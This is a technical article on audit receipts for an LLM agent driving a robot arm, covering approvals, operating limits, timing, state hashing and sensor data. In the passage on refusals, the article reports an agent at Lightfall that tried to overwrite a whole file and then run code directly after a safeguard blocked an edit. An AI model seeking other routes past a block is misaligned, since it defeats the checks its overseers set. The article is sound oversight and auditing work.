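*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that even single-use permissions can fail. Suppose the operator approves a move, the software issues a permission, and the arm moves, but the software crashes before recording the result. After restarting, the software finds an approved move with no result and issues a new permission. The arm then moves a second time on the same approval, even though each permission was used only once.

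The remedy is to count how often the software has acted on each approval, store the count where it will survive a crash, and raise it before sending the command. If the system crashes after raising the count but before the motion, the operator has to approve the action again, which is a minor inconvenience.

Shah and Kathrotia also report an earlier study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, and the checker flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. In their own test of 240 runs, half with planted faults, their full records led to the exact step that caused the fault in 98.3% of faulty runs. Without the fields for authorization and the state of the model's server, this fell to 65%. The test used faults in software tasks and did not separate the effects of the two groups of fields, but it suggests that approvals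 are worth recording.

### Which limits applied

The receipt needs the operating envelope's identifier, version number and hash. An investigator can use the identifier and version number to find the right document, and the hash to check whether somebody has edited it since.

The hash has to cover the actual limits. The example token from Helixar Labs names its forbidden zones (`zone_personnel_A`, for example) but does not give their boundaries. If somebody redraws that zone on another server, the token and its signature stay valid. The hashed document should contain the zone's coordinates, the speed and force limits, and the permitted tools and hours. The issuer must also publish how it computes the hash. Farley warns in an IETF draft that the hash is otherwise just an opaque label.

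A hash can correctly match a record of limits that were not in force. If the software hashes a configuration file on its own server and a technician raises the speed limit in the controller, the hash will still match the old limit. Toraman forbids verifiers from concluding from a policy hash that the policy was in force. The safest source is the controller, so the software should read the limits from it just before the move and record when it did so.

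HDP-P and Toraman's format use the word "policy" differently. In robotics it often means the trained model that chooses the movements, so `policy_hash` in HDP-P is a hash of the model's weights. Toraman's `policyHash` is a hash of the rules that determine whether an action is allowed. If a designer combining the formats copies one hash into the other's field, the receipt will still be valid but will contain the wrong hash.

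### What the time means

In the bare log line, 14:03:11 could be when the call arrived or when the arm stopped four seconds later. The formats also differ, as Toraman and Farley record when the issuer made the receipt, while Sahu records the time of the action. At 0.25 m/s the arm covers 25 cm in a second, and the zone begins only 30 cm from its straight path. An error of one second could therefore change an investigator's finding about where the arm was when the worker stepped in.

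The arm's receipt should have separate times for the decision, the dispatch of the command and the end of the motion. All three come from the issuer's clock, which the issuer can set. Sharif allows a signed timestamp from an outside authority, which shows that the record existed by a certain time.

Verification software may miss even impossible dates and times. Toraman gave five verifier programs a receipt dated month 13, day 45, hour 99, and all five accepted it. They also accepted a receipt that marked the same action as both a simulation and a real execution. Under the draft, verifiers are supposed to reject both, so a designer should check for such cases rather than assume that existing software does.

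### How much movement one receipt should cover

According to Helixar Labs, planning takes 10 to 100 ms per step, and a robot's low-level control loop runs at 1 kHz or faster. The 4 s move therefore involves about 4,000 motor commands, all from one tool call. A designer could write a receipt for each motor command or one for the whole call.

Storage and processing time are weaker arguments against the first option than they seem. In the tests by Shah and Kathrotia, an action record averaged 711 bytes and took a median of 22 µs to produce. At 1,000 records a second, the move would generate 2.8 MB and an eight-hour shift about 20 GB. Producing the records would use about 2% of the available time. Signing every record and forcing it to disk would probably take much longer.

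Timing is a bigger obstacle. A control loop has to finish each cycle on schedule, and an occasional slow write could make the arm stop or jerk. Helixar Labs rules out authorization checks inside the loop for this reason. The extra receipts would also add little. Nobody authorizes motor commands one at a time, so all 4,000 receipts would repeat the same approval and envelope. The position readings are worth keeping, but they can go in one file, with its hash in the receipt.

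One receipt per tool call can be too coarse. On 19 May 2026, a scientist using Lightfall, the control software in Berkeley, asked its agent for an "autonomous scan" that moved two detector axes. The agent started a program that visited ten initial positions and then used a statistical model to choose each further position from the measurements so far. A single receipt would have covered many moves that neither the scientist nor the agent had chosen individually.

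*DynaHarness* suggests a better unit to record, the bounded command. Each accepted command specifies a skill, physical parameters, a maximum number of steps and a time limit. The language model plans only when asked, while a supervising program makes decisions twice a second, the controller runs 20 times a second and a safety check runs 50 times a second. In one simulated task, the supervising program refused a push at step 10 and substituted a pick and a place, and the task finished at step 245. Recording by command gives separate entries for the refused push, the pick and the place, instead of an entry for each of the 245 steps. The system's designers use these records to diagnose failures, which is close to what an accident investigator does.

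For the arm, a call to `move_part` with one target is one bounded command and needs one receipt. If a call starts several moves, each move with its own target should have a receipt that includes the original call's identifier. A new receipt should also begin if the envelope changes or an operator takes over partway through.

### Writing the records in order

One receipt can consist of several linked records. For a physical action, the software should write three:

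1. When the tool call arrives, the software checks it against the rules and the envelope and obtains any approval it needs. It then writes an intent record with the fields above and the decision, and waits until the record is safely on disk.
2. If the decision was to allow the move, the software marks the permission as used, writes a dispatch record, and only then sends the command to the controller, together with the receipt's identifier.
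3. When the controller reports that the arm has finished, stopped or failed, or when it hasn't reported by a deadline, the software writes an outcome record.

Helixar Labs requires the log entry to be written before the command is sent to the motors. Sharif explains that a record written afterwards can document an action but can't prove that any check preceded it. When a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the AI Act changes something outside itself, Sharif requires two linked records, one before the action and one after. AI in machinery comes under a different annex, so keeping both records would be voluntary for the arm's designer.

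In Sharif's format, "success" in a record written before the action means that the software authorized the action, and the arm may never have moved. The writer also supplies the label that marks a record as written beforehand, and could add it later. For stronger proof of the timing, the software can send a hash of the record to an outside party before the arm starts.

If the software crashes, the missing records narrow down what happened:

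| Records on disk | What may have happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the arm moved | Someone used the hand-held control, another program sent the command, or the recorder failed | Check the controller's own log |
| Intent only | The controller received no command, if the software kept to the order | Check the cell and ask for permission again |
| Intent and dispatch | The arm stood still, stopped partway or finished | Treat the move as possibly done, inspect the arm, and don't retry automatically |
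| Intent, dispatch and outcome | The controller reported a result | Compare the report with other evidence |
| Outcome without dispatch | The software broke the order, or somebody removed a record | Investigate the recorder as well |

The receipt's identifier is especially useful when only the intent and dispatch records survive. If the controller stored the identifier, an investigator can use it to look up what the controller did with that command.

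After a crash, Sharif requires a recovery record that documents the gap. If a session ended without a closing record, the monitoring system should add one with the outcome "failure". This suits office software better than a robot arm, which may have completed its move while the computer was down. Sharif's format has five outcomes, none of them "unknown", and Sahu's has only a true-or-false field for success. A designer should add "unknown", because a false "failure" could lead the agent to repeat a move it had already completed.

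### Refusals and timeouts

A refused call causes no movement, but it can explain the next call, as the arm's refused 2 s request does. The Lightfall team saw a more striking case when its agent tried to rename a label on a control panel. A safeguard blocked the edit, so the agent tried to overwrite the whole file with another tool, and then tried to run code directly. The safeguards blocked both attempts, and the agent stopped and asked the user what to do.

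The record of a refusal should include the reason. Farley distinguishes a refusal by an outside policy from one by the agent itself. Sharif lists standard reason codes, such as a missing permission or a stale timestamp, but none for excessive speed or force, so a robot maker would have to define those. *DynaHarness* keeps refusals in the record so that engineers can distinguish a command the robot never attempted from one it tried and failed to carry out.

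The receipt should use different codes for approval and controller timeouts, such as `approval_timeout` and `controller_timeout`. If the operator never answers a request for approval, the new move hasn't started, but if the controller never answers a command, the arm may have moved. Helixar Labs requires a safe stop when an approval request times out, and warns that someone could stall a robot by withholding answers.

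### How the 2026 formats compare

None of the five formats below covers everything the arm needs.

| | Toraman | Farley | Sharif | Sahu | Helixar Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Identifier; model optional | Trust tier, optional | Identifier and version; model optional | Name optional | Hash of model weights |
| Command | Action identifier, hash of arguments | Tool name; hash of input optional | Tool name, hash of arguments | Action identifier, arguments in any form | Class of action |
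| Authority | Category; approver's name optional | Allow, deny, limit the rate or hold for approval | Policy reference and human override, both optional | User's name optional | Token signed by a person, plus any confirmations |
| Limits | Hash of rules, optional | Hash of rules, optional | No field of their own | No field of their own | Speed, force and named zones in the token |
| Write order | Not fixed; seven possible verdicts | Decision first, later result in another receipt | Before for refusals; before and after for some high-risk systems | One record with a success flag | Before the motors receive a command |
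| Physical content | None | None | None | Only what the issuer puts in the arguments | Machine, cell and limits |

HDP-P has the most physical content, but almost all of it is in the token. For each action, HDP-P requires a log entry with the time, the class of action, hashes of the token and the model, and any confirmations. The entry doesn't have to include the distance, the duration or the result. An investigator who had only these required entries would know that the arm was permitted to work within 0.25 m/s and 50 N, but not what the agent told it to do.

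A practical design would take the envelope and machine fields from HDP-P, the paired records from Sharif, and the separate treatment of policies and approvers from Toraman. Toraman's format doesn't allow extra fields, so the physical fields would have to go in a separate signed file that refers to the receipt. Sahu's format is the easiest to adapt because its arguments field can hold anything and the signature covers it.

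The other four formats are individual IETF drafts, and the versions compared here expire between 16 February and 2 March 2027.

### What a working laboratory records

Lightfall already records some of this information. The software has been in testing since early 2026 at COSMIC-Scattering, an X-ray experiment station at the Advanced Light Source, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its agent. According to Pandolfi and colleagues, it writes every request to the agent and every tool call to a logbook, with all parameters and the identity of the logged-in person. For the scan on 19 May, the logbook contains the tool calls and an identifier that links to the measurements.

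The agent must get the operator's approval through a yes-or-no prompt in the chat before moving a motor farther than a set distance. For shorter moves, the logged-in person may have approved only the original request. That is a reasonable compromise when a scientist is at the controls, but it means the name in the logbook identifies who started the work without showing that they approved each move.

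Pandolfi and colleagues consider a session fully reconstructible from the record. That seems fair for the requests and measurements, but they describe no signatures or hashes on the logbook entries, so an outsider would have to trust the laboratory. They also don't include the motion limits among the logged items. Those limits are in the device controllers, so an investigator would need the controllers' settings as well as the logbook. The controllers block unsafe commands whether they come from a person or an agent, and the team deliberately keeps the agent and its tools out of the safety system.

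### The arm's record

A rule allowed the 14:03 move under a permission the shift leader had signed that morning, and no person approved the move itself. The hashes are shortened, and the arguments are stored as text, exactly as the agent sent them.

```
{
  "record": "intent",
  "receipt_id": "cell4-000318",
  "agent": {
    "id": "cell4-planner",
    "version": "2.1.0",
    "model": "vendor-model-2026-10-01",
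    "instructions_hash": "sha256:5be0..."
  },
  "request": {
    "tool": "move_part",
    "tool_version": "1.4.2",
    "arguments": {"distance_m": "0.6", "duration_s": "4"}
  },
  "command": {"target_mm": [900, 200, 150], "duration_ms": 4000},
  "machine": {"serial": "ARM-20417", "cell": "cell-4"},
  "authority": {
    "decision": "allowed",
    "decided_by": "policy",
    "rule": "routine-moves-v3",
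    "rule_hash": "sha256:91c7...",
    "delegated_by": "shift-leader-07",
    "delegation_hash": "sha256:e40a...",
    "human_approval": "none"
  },
  "permission": {
    "id": "perm-88213",
    "command_hash": "sha256:07fd...",
    "max_uses": 1,
    "expires": "2026-11-12T14:03:13.000Z"
  },
  "envelope": {
    "id": "cell4-shared-space",
    "version": 12,
    "hash": "sha256:c3d8...",
    "read_from": "controller",
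    "read_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:11.215Z"
  },
  "earlier_refusal": "cell4-000317",
  "decided_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:11.240Z"
}
{
  "record": "dispatch",
  "receipt_id": "cell4-000318",
  "permission_uses": 1,
  "dispatched_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:11.262Z"
}
{
  "record": "outcome",
  "receipt_id": "cell4-000318",
  "reported_by": "controller",
  "reported_outcome": "succeeded",
  "reported_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:15.301Z"
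}
```

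## Recording the machine's state before and after the action

The record of the 14:03 move covers the order, the permission and the controller's final report. It doesn't show where the arm started, what it was holding or whether anyone was in the zone. Those facts belong in two snapshots, one read just before the arm moves (the pre-state) and one read after it stops (the post-state). None of the five formats compared above has a field designed for either snapshot. Toraman's comes closest, with an optional hash of the inputs to a policy decision, which would cover the pre-state if the pre-state were among those inputs.

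### Choosing the fields

According to Winfield and colleagues, modern flight recorders store the aircraft's movements, the condition of its components, sensor data on its surroundings, and autopilot settings such as the selected heading and altitude. A robot arm's state includes the same kinds of information, and its controller can supply hundreds of these values.

A workable rule is to record a field if a limit in the operating envelope refers to it, or if somebody deciding who is liable would ask about it. The designer goes through the envelope line by line and writes down which readings are needed to check each limit, then does the same with the questions from the lawyer, the insurer and the engineer. For the arm, this gives the following list:

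| Field | Limit or question it serves |
|---|---|
| Joint angles | Was the arm clear of the zone when it started? |
| Speed | Was it standing still, or still finishing an earlier move? |
| Load and fitted tool | Was the gripper carrying more than the approved weight, or something sharp? |
| Safety mode | Were the speed limit and the protective stop active? |
| Active alarms and overdue service | Did the employer run the arm with a known fault, such as a worn brake? |
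| Software and configuration versions | Had anybody changed the limits since the last move? |
| People and objects nearby, and the condition of the sensors that detect them | Was the worker already in the zone? |

A check can miss an error if it leaves out a single field. In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that change engineering designs. One test called for a cooling plate with twelve channels, each 1.6 mm wide, but they deliberately built the channels 2.4 mm wide. The software accepted the part because it checked the number of channels, the wall thickness and the number of mounting holes, but not the channel width.

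The rule's weakness is that someone has to foresee the questions. A designer can compensate by keeping only the listed fields in the state record and storing a wider set of readings in a separate sensor file.

The last row of the table needs the most care because a scanner with a loose cable detects nobody even when someone is in the zone. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka et al., 2022) describes a black box for robots that move hospital beds. Separate monitors check whether the robot's computer recognises each laser scanner and whether the scanner is still sending data. With that status recorded beside the reading, an investigator can tell an empty zone from a failed scanner.

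A missing reading should appear in the record as "unknown". In another test by Wang and colleagues, an agent rebuilt a bracket with a hole 1.8 mm from the edge of the plate, where the rules required at least 4 mm. The tool's record flagged the problem, but the program reading the record looked for the flag in the wrong place, found nothing and approved the bracket.

Wang and colleagues removed four required readings at random to measure how often waiting for missing data delays harmless changes. When each reading had a 20% chance of being missing, software that waited for the data held up 55.5% of the harmless changes, while software that treated "unknown" as a pass let through 48 of 200 hazardous ones. When the chance was 1%, the figures were 5% and 2 of 200. Waiting is the better choice for an arm that shares its cell with people. If a factory finds the delays intolerable, it should fix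 the sensors rather than treat unknowns as passes.

The readings come from several devices at slightly different times, so each source needs its own timestamp. The hospital robots' black box uses the time supplied with each reading, or its own clock if there is none. Its own clock records when the data arrived, which can hide a delay. *Traceable World State* (2026), a format for robots' records of their surroundings, records the time of an observation separately from the time of the update. It also numbers the snapshots so that software can reject an old one that arrives late.

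### Making the state hash

The receipt needs only a hash of the state, while the full state record stays in storage. Making a hash that somebody else can reproduce takes four steps. The example uses only one of the arm's six joints and three other readings to keep it short.

**Fix the units and the rounding.** The designer chooses a unit and a step for each field and publishes them.

| Reading | Raw value | Rule | Recorded value |
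|---|---|---|---|
| Joint 1 | 31.40372° | Nearest tenth of a degree | 314 |
| Load | 1.8473 kg | Nearest 10 g, written in grams | 1850 |
| Speed | 0.00018 m/s | Up to the next whole mm/s | 1 |
| Zone | No person detected, scanner working | One of "clear", "occupied", "unknown" | "clear" |

Speed is rounded up because rounding to the nearest millimetre per second would record 0.2504 m/s as 250 mm/s and hide a breach of the 0.25 m/s limit. Joint angles can be rounded more coarsely, to a tenth of a degree, because at a reach of 1 m that step moves the gripper by less than 2 mm, and the zone is 300 mm away.

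**The data should be in canonical form before it is hashed.** JSON, the text format of these receipts, allows the same data to be written with its fields in any order and with or without spaces, and each version has a different hash. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785) defines a single version by sorting the fields by name, removing optional spaces and fixing how numbers are written. It is an informational document rather than an internet standard, but several of the receipt drafts use it.

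**Add a random salt.** A salt is a random value that the software generates afresh for each record, here 32 hexadecimal digits (128 bits), and stores with the data. The record then looks like this:

```
{"joint_1_tenth_deg":314,"load_g":1850,"observed_at":"2026-11-12T14:03:11.180Z","salt":"<32 random hex digits>","speed_mm_s":1,"zone":"clear"}
```

**Hash the result.** The software computes the SHA-256 hash of exactly those bytes and puts it in the receipt:

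```
"state_hash": "sha256:<64 hex digits computed from the line above>"
```

RFC 8785 doesn't standardize units or rounding. The same joint angle can be recorded as 314 tenths of a degree or as 31.4 degrees, and both are in canonical form but produce different hashes. In one of the comparisons by Wang and colleagues, a simpler set of checks rejected a good design because it treated a difference in units as a difference in the part. Toraman points out a similar problem with optional fields, because leaving a field out and setting it to `null` give different bytes. The published description of the record therefore also has to specify the units, the rounding, and whether unused optional fields are left out or set to `null`.

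### Why raw readings don't work

If the controller stores a position of 0.3 m as a 32-bit number and another program copies it into a 64-bit one, the copy becomes 0.30000001192092896. RFC 8785 preserves all those digits, so an investigator who recomputes the hash from a log containing 0.3 gets a mismatch and may suspect tampering. Recording the position as a whole number of fixed units, like the distances in the command, avoids this. Storing the exact bytes that were hashed also helps, because the mismatch arises when a database or another program rewrites them.

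Hashing raw readings is even worse for detecting whether the arm has moved. Sensor noise might change a resting joint's reading from 31.40372° to 31.40369°, and the two readings would have completely different hashes.

Rounding reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If two readings of a stationary joint differ by 0.002° and the step is 0.1°, the chance that they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary is 0.002 / 0.1, or 2%. For six joints, the chance that at least one rounds differently is 1 − 0.98⁶, so a still arm would appear to have moved in about 11% of comparisons. Even if the readings match, the time and the salt make every hash different. To compare two states, an investigator has to open both records and compare the numbers.

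### What the hash leaves unprotected

Comparing two hashes doesn't show how far apart the recorded states are. If the gripper is 1 mm from its earlier position, the new hash looks just as different as if the gripper were across the room. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes an archive of evidence about agents, uses hashes only to distinguish an unchanged record from one that no longer matches.

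As with camera footage, the hash of a state record is useless once the record is deleted. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, deliberately erases the stored contents when the retention period ends but keeps the chain of hashes, which still passes verification. That is a sensible way to handle personal data, but after an injury the lawyer could prove that a state record once existed but couldn't read it. The employer should keep the state records and their salts at least as long as the receipts.

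Without a salt, outsiders can guess a simple state from its hash, just as they can guess the hashed arguments of a command. For a door, they can hash "open" and "closed" and see which one matches. A longer record is not much safer when most of it is predictable. Somebody who knows the arm's resting pose, its usual load and the time of the reading needs at most three attempts to learn whether the zone was clear, occupied or unknown. With a 128-bit salt, the same person would also have to guess the salt, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

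The keyed hash that Toraman allows for guessable values also prevents this, but one key may protect thousands of records, and revealing it to open one record exposes the others to guessing. Revealing a salt opens only the record it belongs to, so salts are better suited to evidence that the employer may have to hand over one record at a time.

The salt has to stay out of the receipt. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an individual draft posted at the IETF, lets an issuer refer to outside data by its hash and size, with an optional preview of the first 256 characters. The record above is 152 characters long with the salt filled in, so the preview would show the whole record, including the salt.

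### Showing one field without the rest

The worker's lawyer may need to know only whether the zone was clear. The employer may not want to reveal the load, the tool or the exact pose, which could give away how it makes its product. If a single hash covers the whole record, the employer has to disclose all of it or none of it.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the fields separately and then combining the hashes in pairs. For a state with eight fields, A to H, where H is the zone, the software hashes each field's name and value with a separate salt. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result to get AB, then does the same for the other pairs. It repeats this pairing until one hash remains, the root, which goes into the receipt.

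To disclose the zone, the employer hands over its name, value and salt, along with the hashes G, EF and ABCD. The lawyer's expert can then recompute the root:

```
H    = hash("zone", "clear", salt of H)
GH   = hash(G, H)
EFGH = hash(EF, GH)
root = hash(ABCD, EFGH)    compare with the root in the receipt
```

If the two roots match, the zone field was "clear" when the issuer signed the receipt, and the expert has learned nothing about the other seven fields. The proof takes three extra hashes, or 96 bytes. Doubling the number of fields adds one more hash, so a state with 1,024 fields would need ten.

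Every field needs its own salt, because a shared salt would let the expert guess the neighbouring values. Each field's name must be part of its hash, or the employer could pass off "clear" from one zone as the reading for another. The software should also mark single fields and joined pairs differently before hashing them, so that nobody can present a pair as a field.

Selective disclosure also lets the employer mislead, for example by revealing "zone: clear" and withholding "scanner: fault". The receipt should therefore refer to a public list of all the field names, so the lawyer knows what else to ask for.

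A Merkle tree is arguably more trouble than it is worth for only eight fields. The receipt could list eight salted hashes instead, which take 256 bytes rather than 32 but are much easier to explain in court. The tree is useful for states with hundreds of fields.

### How old the pre-state is

The world can change between when a sensor reads it and when a robot arm moves. Programmers call this interval a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found possible gaps of this kind in 56 of 66 test tasks for software agents. In each, an early step read something, such as a calendar, and a later step relied on it being unchanged.

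In AI agents, the model accounts for much of the delay between observation and action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) attributes this delay in web-browsing agents to the time the model needs to interpret a page and choose an action, while the page keeps changing. If a model takes 8 s to plan a robot arm's move, a person walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 12 m in that time. A camera image from the start of planning therefore does not show that the zone was empty when the arm started moving.

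The receipt should therefore record the state the agent saw separately from the state the software read just before sending the command. The agent's view helps to explain why it asked for the move. The software's reading shows whether the move was acceptable at that moment, so the receipt should also show how old that reading was. In the example, the scanner took its reading at 14:03:11.180 and the software sent the command at 14:03:11.262, 82 ms later. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 12 cm in that time. The reading's timestamp must come from the scanner, because the software connected to it may return a stored value. The scanner's clock must also agree with the clock used to time the command.

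The software also needs a rule for what to do if something has changed. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a method that rechecks every action when it takes effect and suspends the agent's work if a relevant part of the observed state has a new version. The restriction to relevant parts matters a great deal, as an experiment with databases shows.

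In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had agents propose operations such as restarting a job or deleting a file, then changed the data before each operation took effect. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless. A check that blocked the operation if anything had changed stopped all 1,600 harmless cases. A check on the version number of the relevant record stopped 80% of them. A third check, which tested only the facts that made the operation safe, stopped none. All three prevented every unsafe operation covered by the experiment's safety conditions, but the third missed all five extra hazards outside those conditions.

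If the arm refused to move whenever its state hash changed, sensor noise alone would stop it. The software should instead check that the zone is clear, the safety mode is correct and the load is within its limit. This check would still miss any hazard that its list of fields doesn't cover.

Zheng and colleagues also tested having the model report which version it had seen. Some models copied the number wrongly, and if the wrong number matched the new version, the check passed. This allowed unsafe operations in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the software kept the number. The age of the arm's pre-state should likewise never come from the agent.

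### What the drift tests found

Wang and colleagues tested the same kind of gap in a "drift" scenario, though on design files rather than machines. Their agents prepare changes to a part and submit them to an official baseline, the version the factory works from. In a drift episode, the reference the agent relied on changes before its submission takes effect, for instance because another task has updated the baseline.

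Eight drift tasks, each run with three random seeds, gave 24 episodes for each combination of agent and checks. One agent followed a script and the other was a Qwen3.6 language model with 35 billion parameters. The simpler checks compared versions before accepting a change, and the full checks added engineering rules. A program simulated the design tools.

| Agent | Checks | Unsafe attempts | Blocked | Hazardous changes accepted | Episodes completed |
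|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Simpler | 24 | 9 | 15 | 9 of 24 |
| Scripted | Full | 24 | 24 | 0 | 21 of 24 |
| Language model | Simpler | 15 | 9 | 6 | 17 of 24 |
| Language model | Full | 27 | 27 | 0 | 17 of 24 |

With the full checks, the language model completed as many episodes as with the simpler ones and handed the other seven to a person. The zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because the same team wrote both the rules and the test program that decided what counted as unsafe. Wang and colleagues say that such results show agreement with a specification and are not a safety probability.

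In a direct test of the timing, the software refused all 200 submissions when the baseline changed just before they would have taken effect, and accepted all 200 when it changed just afterwards. In a later test with a different database, the software refused all 16,481 submissions that came too late.

A robot arm can't check a condition and act on it in one indivisible step, as a database can, because only a locked gate would stop a person from walking into the room after the check. Even a pre-state recorded at the instant a 4 s move begins covers only the start of the move, and somebody could walk 6 m before it ends. The scanner and the controller therefore have to protect people during the move, and the evidence that they did so has to come from readings taken during it.

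### When to read the post-state

A tool call can return before the machine has stopped moving. Some tools return as soon as the controller accepts the command. Others return when the arm reaches its target, though it may still be swinging. The *Acta* draft has a field for the duration of a tool call, but this excludes any movement after the call returns, so readers can't use it to tell when the machine came to rest.

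Suppose the gripper swings by 2 mm when the arm stops, and the swing shrinks by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every 0.2 s. The swing then takes 0.2 × ln(20), or about 0.6 s, to fall to 0.1 mm. A practical rule is to wait until every joint has stayed below a very low speed for half a second, and then read the post-state. The wait must have a deadline, and if the arm is still moving at that point, the software should take the reading anyway and mark it as not settled.

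Slow processes need a longer wait before the state is recorded again. In the Korean drying plant, the safety layer wrote a new setpoint and read it back immediately, which confirmed that the controller had the new value but not that the air had reached it. If a chamber closes 63% of the gap to its target temperature every 20 minutes, it needs an hour to close 95%. The receipt for a setpoint change could include an immediate reading of the setpoint and a later temperature reading at a time fixed in advance.

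The software should take one snapshot as soon as the controller reports success, failure or a protective stop, and another once the arm has settled. If the arm has pinned somebody's wrist, a colleague may push it away within seconds, and a snapshot taken only after that would show a harmless pose.

The post-state must also come from a measurement. In one batch of tests by Wang and colleagues, agents using real design tools made 49 official changes, 18 of them to brackets. The tool's own records showed that all 18 had spoiled the mounting holes, but the software passing on the results always reported a match. One bracket had a hole centred at 120.5 mm on a plate about 120 mm long. The equivalent mistake for the arm would be to copy the commanded position into the post-state. The receipt should label each value as measured or calculated.

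With these additions, the dispatch and outcome records for the 14:03 move look like this. The digests are placeholders, and `state_schema` names the public list of fields, units and rounding rules.

```
{
  "record": "dispatch",
  "receipt_id": "cell4-000318",
  "permission_uses": 1,
  "state_schema": "cell4-state-v3",
  "pre_state": {
    "root": "sha256:<root of the pre-state>",
    "oldest_reading_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:11.180Z",
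    "age_at_dispatch_ms": 82
  },
  "dispatched_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:11.262Z"
}
{
  "record": "outcome",
  "receipt_id": "cell4-000318",
  "reported_by": "controller",
  "reported_outcome": "succeeded",
  "reported_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:15.301Z",
  "state_schema": "cell4-state-v3",
  "post_states": [
    {
      "taken": "on_report",
      "root": "sha256:<root of the first post-state>",
      "read_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:15.310Z"
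    },
    {
      "taken": "settled",
      "root": "sha256:<root of the second post-state>",
      "read_at": "2026-11-12T14:03:16.420Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

The settled state recorded after one move should match the state recorded before the next, within the sensors' accuracy. If the arm finished the 14:03 move at one pose and began the following move 20 cm away, something moved it in between, perhaps an operator using the hand-held control, a colleague freeing the worker, or a command that left no receipt.

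## Linking the receipt to sensor data

Sensor readings taken during the 14:03 move can show what happened between the pre-state and the post-state, but even a few seconds of video are far too large for a receipt. The receipt therefore contains a sensor reference, which is a pointer to the stored sensor data and a hash of that data.

### The parts of a reference

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026), a design for recording evidence about automated operations, keeps large files outside its main record. Each reference to such a file contains an identifier and the file's type, length, hash, storage address and retention class. That is enough to fetch a crash report and check that nobody has changed it. A reference to a file of force readings also needs to identify the sensor and its accuracy, because the readings are hard to interpret without that information.

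| Part | Problem a year later without it |
|---|---|
| Device identity | Nobody knows which camera took the images, or whether the employer has since moved or replaced it |
| Calibration record | An investigator can't correct a reading of 47 N from a sensor that was reading 8 N too low |
| Start and end time | Nobody can match the file to the move, or notice that it stops early |
| Sampling rate | A short peak may have fallen between two readings, and nobody can work out how likely that is |
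| Storage location | The file may still exist, but nobody can find it |
| Hash | Nobody can show that this is the file the receipt refers to, or that it is unchanged |
| Retention date | A routine deletion looks the same as the destruction of evidence |

The calibration record should give the date, the instrument the technician compared the sensor with, and the error found. A second calibration soon after an accident is worth paying for. If the force sensor passed in September and passes again in December, it was probably accurate when the accident happened in November.

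In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent calibration figures derived from their laboratory's earlier records. None of the fitted results in those records was linked to its measurement file, and one fit file was attached to the wrong sample. For two samples, the recorded value came from the first fit, although later fits disagreed with it. Nobody had tampered with the records, but a reader could not assume that the file stored beside a number had produced it.

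The sampling rate matters most for brief contacts. If the arm touches a hand for 5 ms and the force sensor takes 100 readings a second, the sensor has a one in two chance of missing the contact. Winfield and colleagues suggest defaults of one reading every 2 s for actuators and short-range sensors and one image every 10 s. At those rates, the arm's 4 s move would get about two readings and have a 40% chance of appearing in an image, though the defaults may suit a slow social robot.

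The reference should also name any filter applied to the sensor data. The black box that Mitrevski and colleagues built for hospital robots can drop readings that have barely changed, which saves space but makes a steady signal look like a failed sensor.

### How much to keep

Suppose the work cell records three kinds of data:

- For each of six joints, the commanded position, the measured position and the motor current, 1,000 times a second at 4 bytes per value (72 kB/s).
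- From a laser scanner, 1,000 distances 25 times a second at 2 bytes each (50 kB/s).
- From an overhead camera, ten images a second of 307,200 bytes each, the image size in an example by Winfield and colleagues (3.07 MB/s).

The total is 3.19 MB/s, and 96% of it comes from the camera. Suppose also that the cell runs one eight-hour shift a day, 250 days a year, and makes 400 moves per shift. The buffer in the table below holds ten minutes of data. An event freezes the data from 30 s before it to 30 s after it, and there are five events per shift. A summary takes 500 bytes per move.

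| Policy | Storage for one year | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 23 TB | Only what happened between readings or out of the sensors' view |
| Rolling buffer, frozen by an event | 240 GB, plus 2 GB for the buffer | Anything that triggers no event |
| Summaries with peak values | 50 MB | The order and timing of what happened during the move |

The buffer preserves the data from an accident only if a trigger freezes it in time. A protective stop, a force above the limit or a person in the zone should each freeze it, as should a button that anyone in the cell can press. Even so, a worker may think little of a sore wrist until the evening, and by then a ten-minute buffer will have overwritten the data from the accident.

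Summaries of sensor data are small and easy to put in the receipt, but they can omit details needed to work out what happened. A summary might give a peak force of 62 N and show that someone was in the zone for 0.8 s, without showing when the peak occurred. If it occurred during those 0.8 s, the arm may have hit the person. If it occurred a second later, the gripper may just have pressed the part into the tray. And if the program that produced the summary had a fault, nobody can recalculate it without the raw data.

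It works better to keep all the joint and scanner data for a year, which takes only 0.9 TB, but only some of the video. The camera's buffer could hold three shifts of video, or about 265 GB, which would give the worker until the next day to report the injury. With the frozen clips, the total is about 1.4 TB, or 6% of the space needed to keep everything.

The software should hash each move's data immediately and put the hash in the outcome record. If it waited until an event froze the buffer, somebody could edit the data first. Freezing the buffer should produce a signed record with a new retention date. The data should also leave the cell quickly. The hospital robots copy theirs to a central server only after finishing a mission and returning to a charging station, so an accident could destroy the only copy. The arm's recorder also needs its own power supply, like the one in the robots' black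 box.

### Clocks

If the camera's clock is 50 ms behind the controller's, an investigator who lines up the two recordings by timestamp will misplace an arm moving at 0.25 m/s by 12.5 mm and a worker walking at 1.5 m/s by 75 mm. A typical quartz clock that gains 20 parts per million drifts by 50 ms in about 42 minutes, so the devices have to correct their clocks continually.

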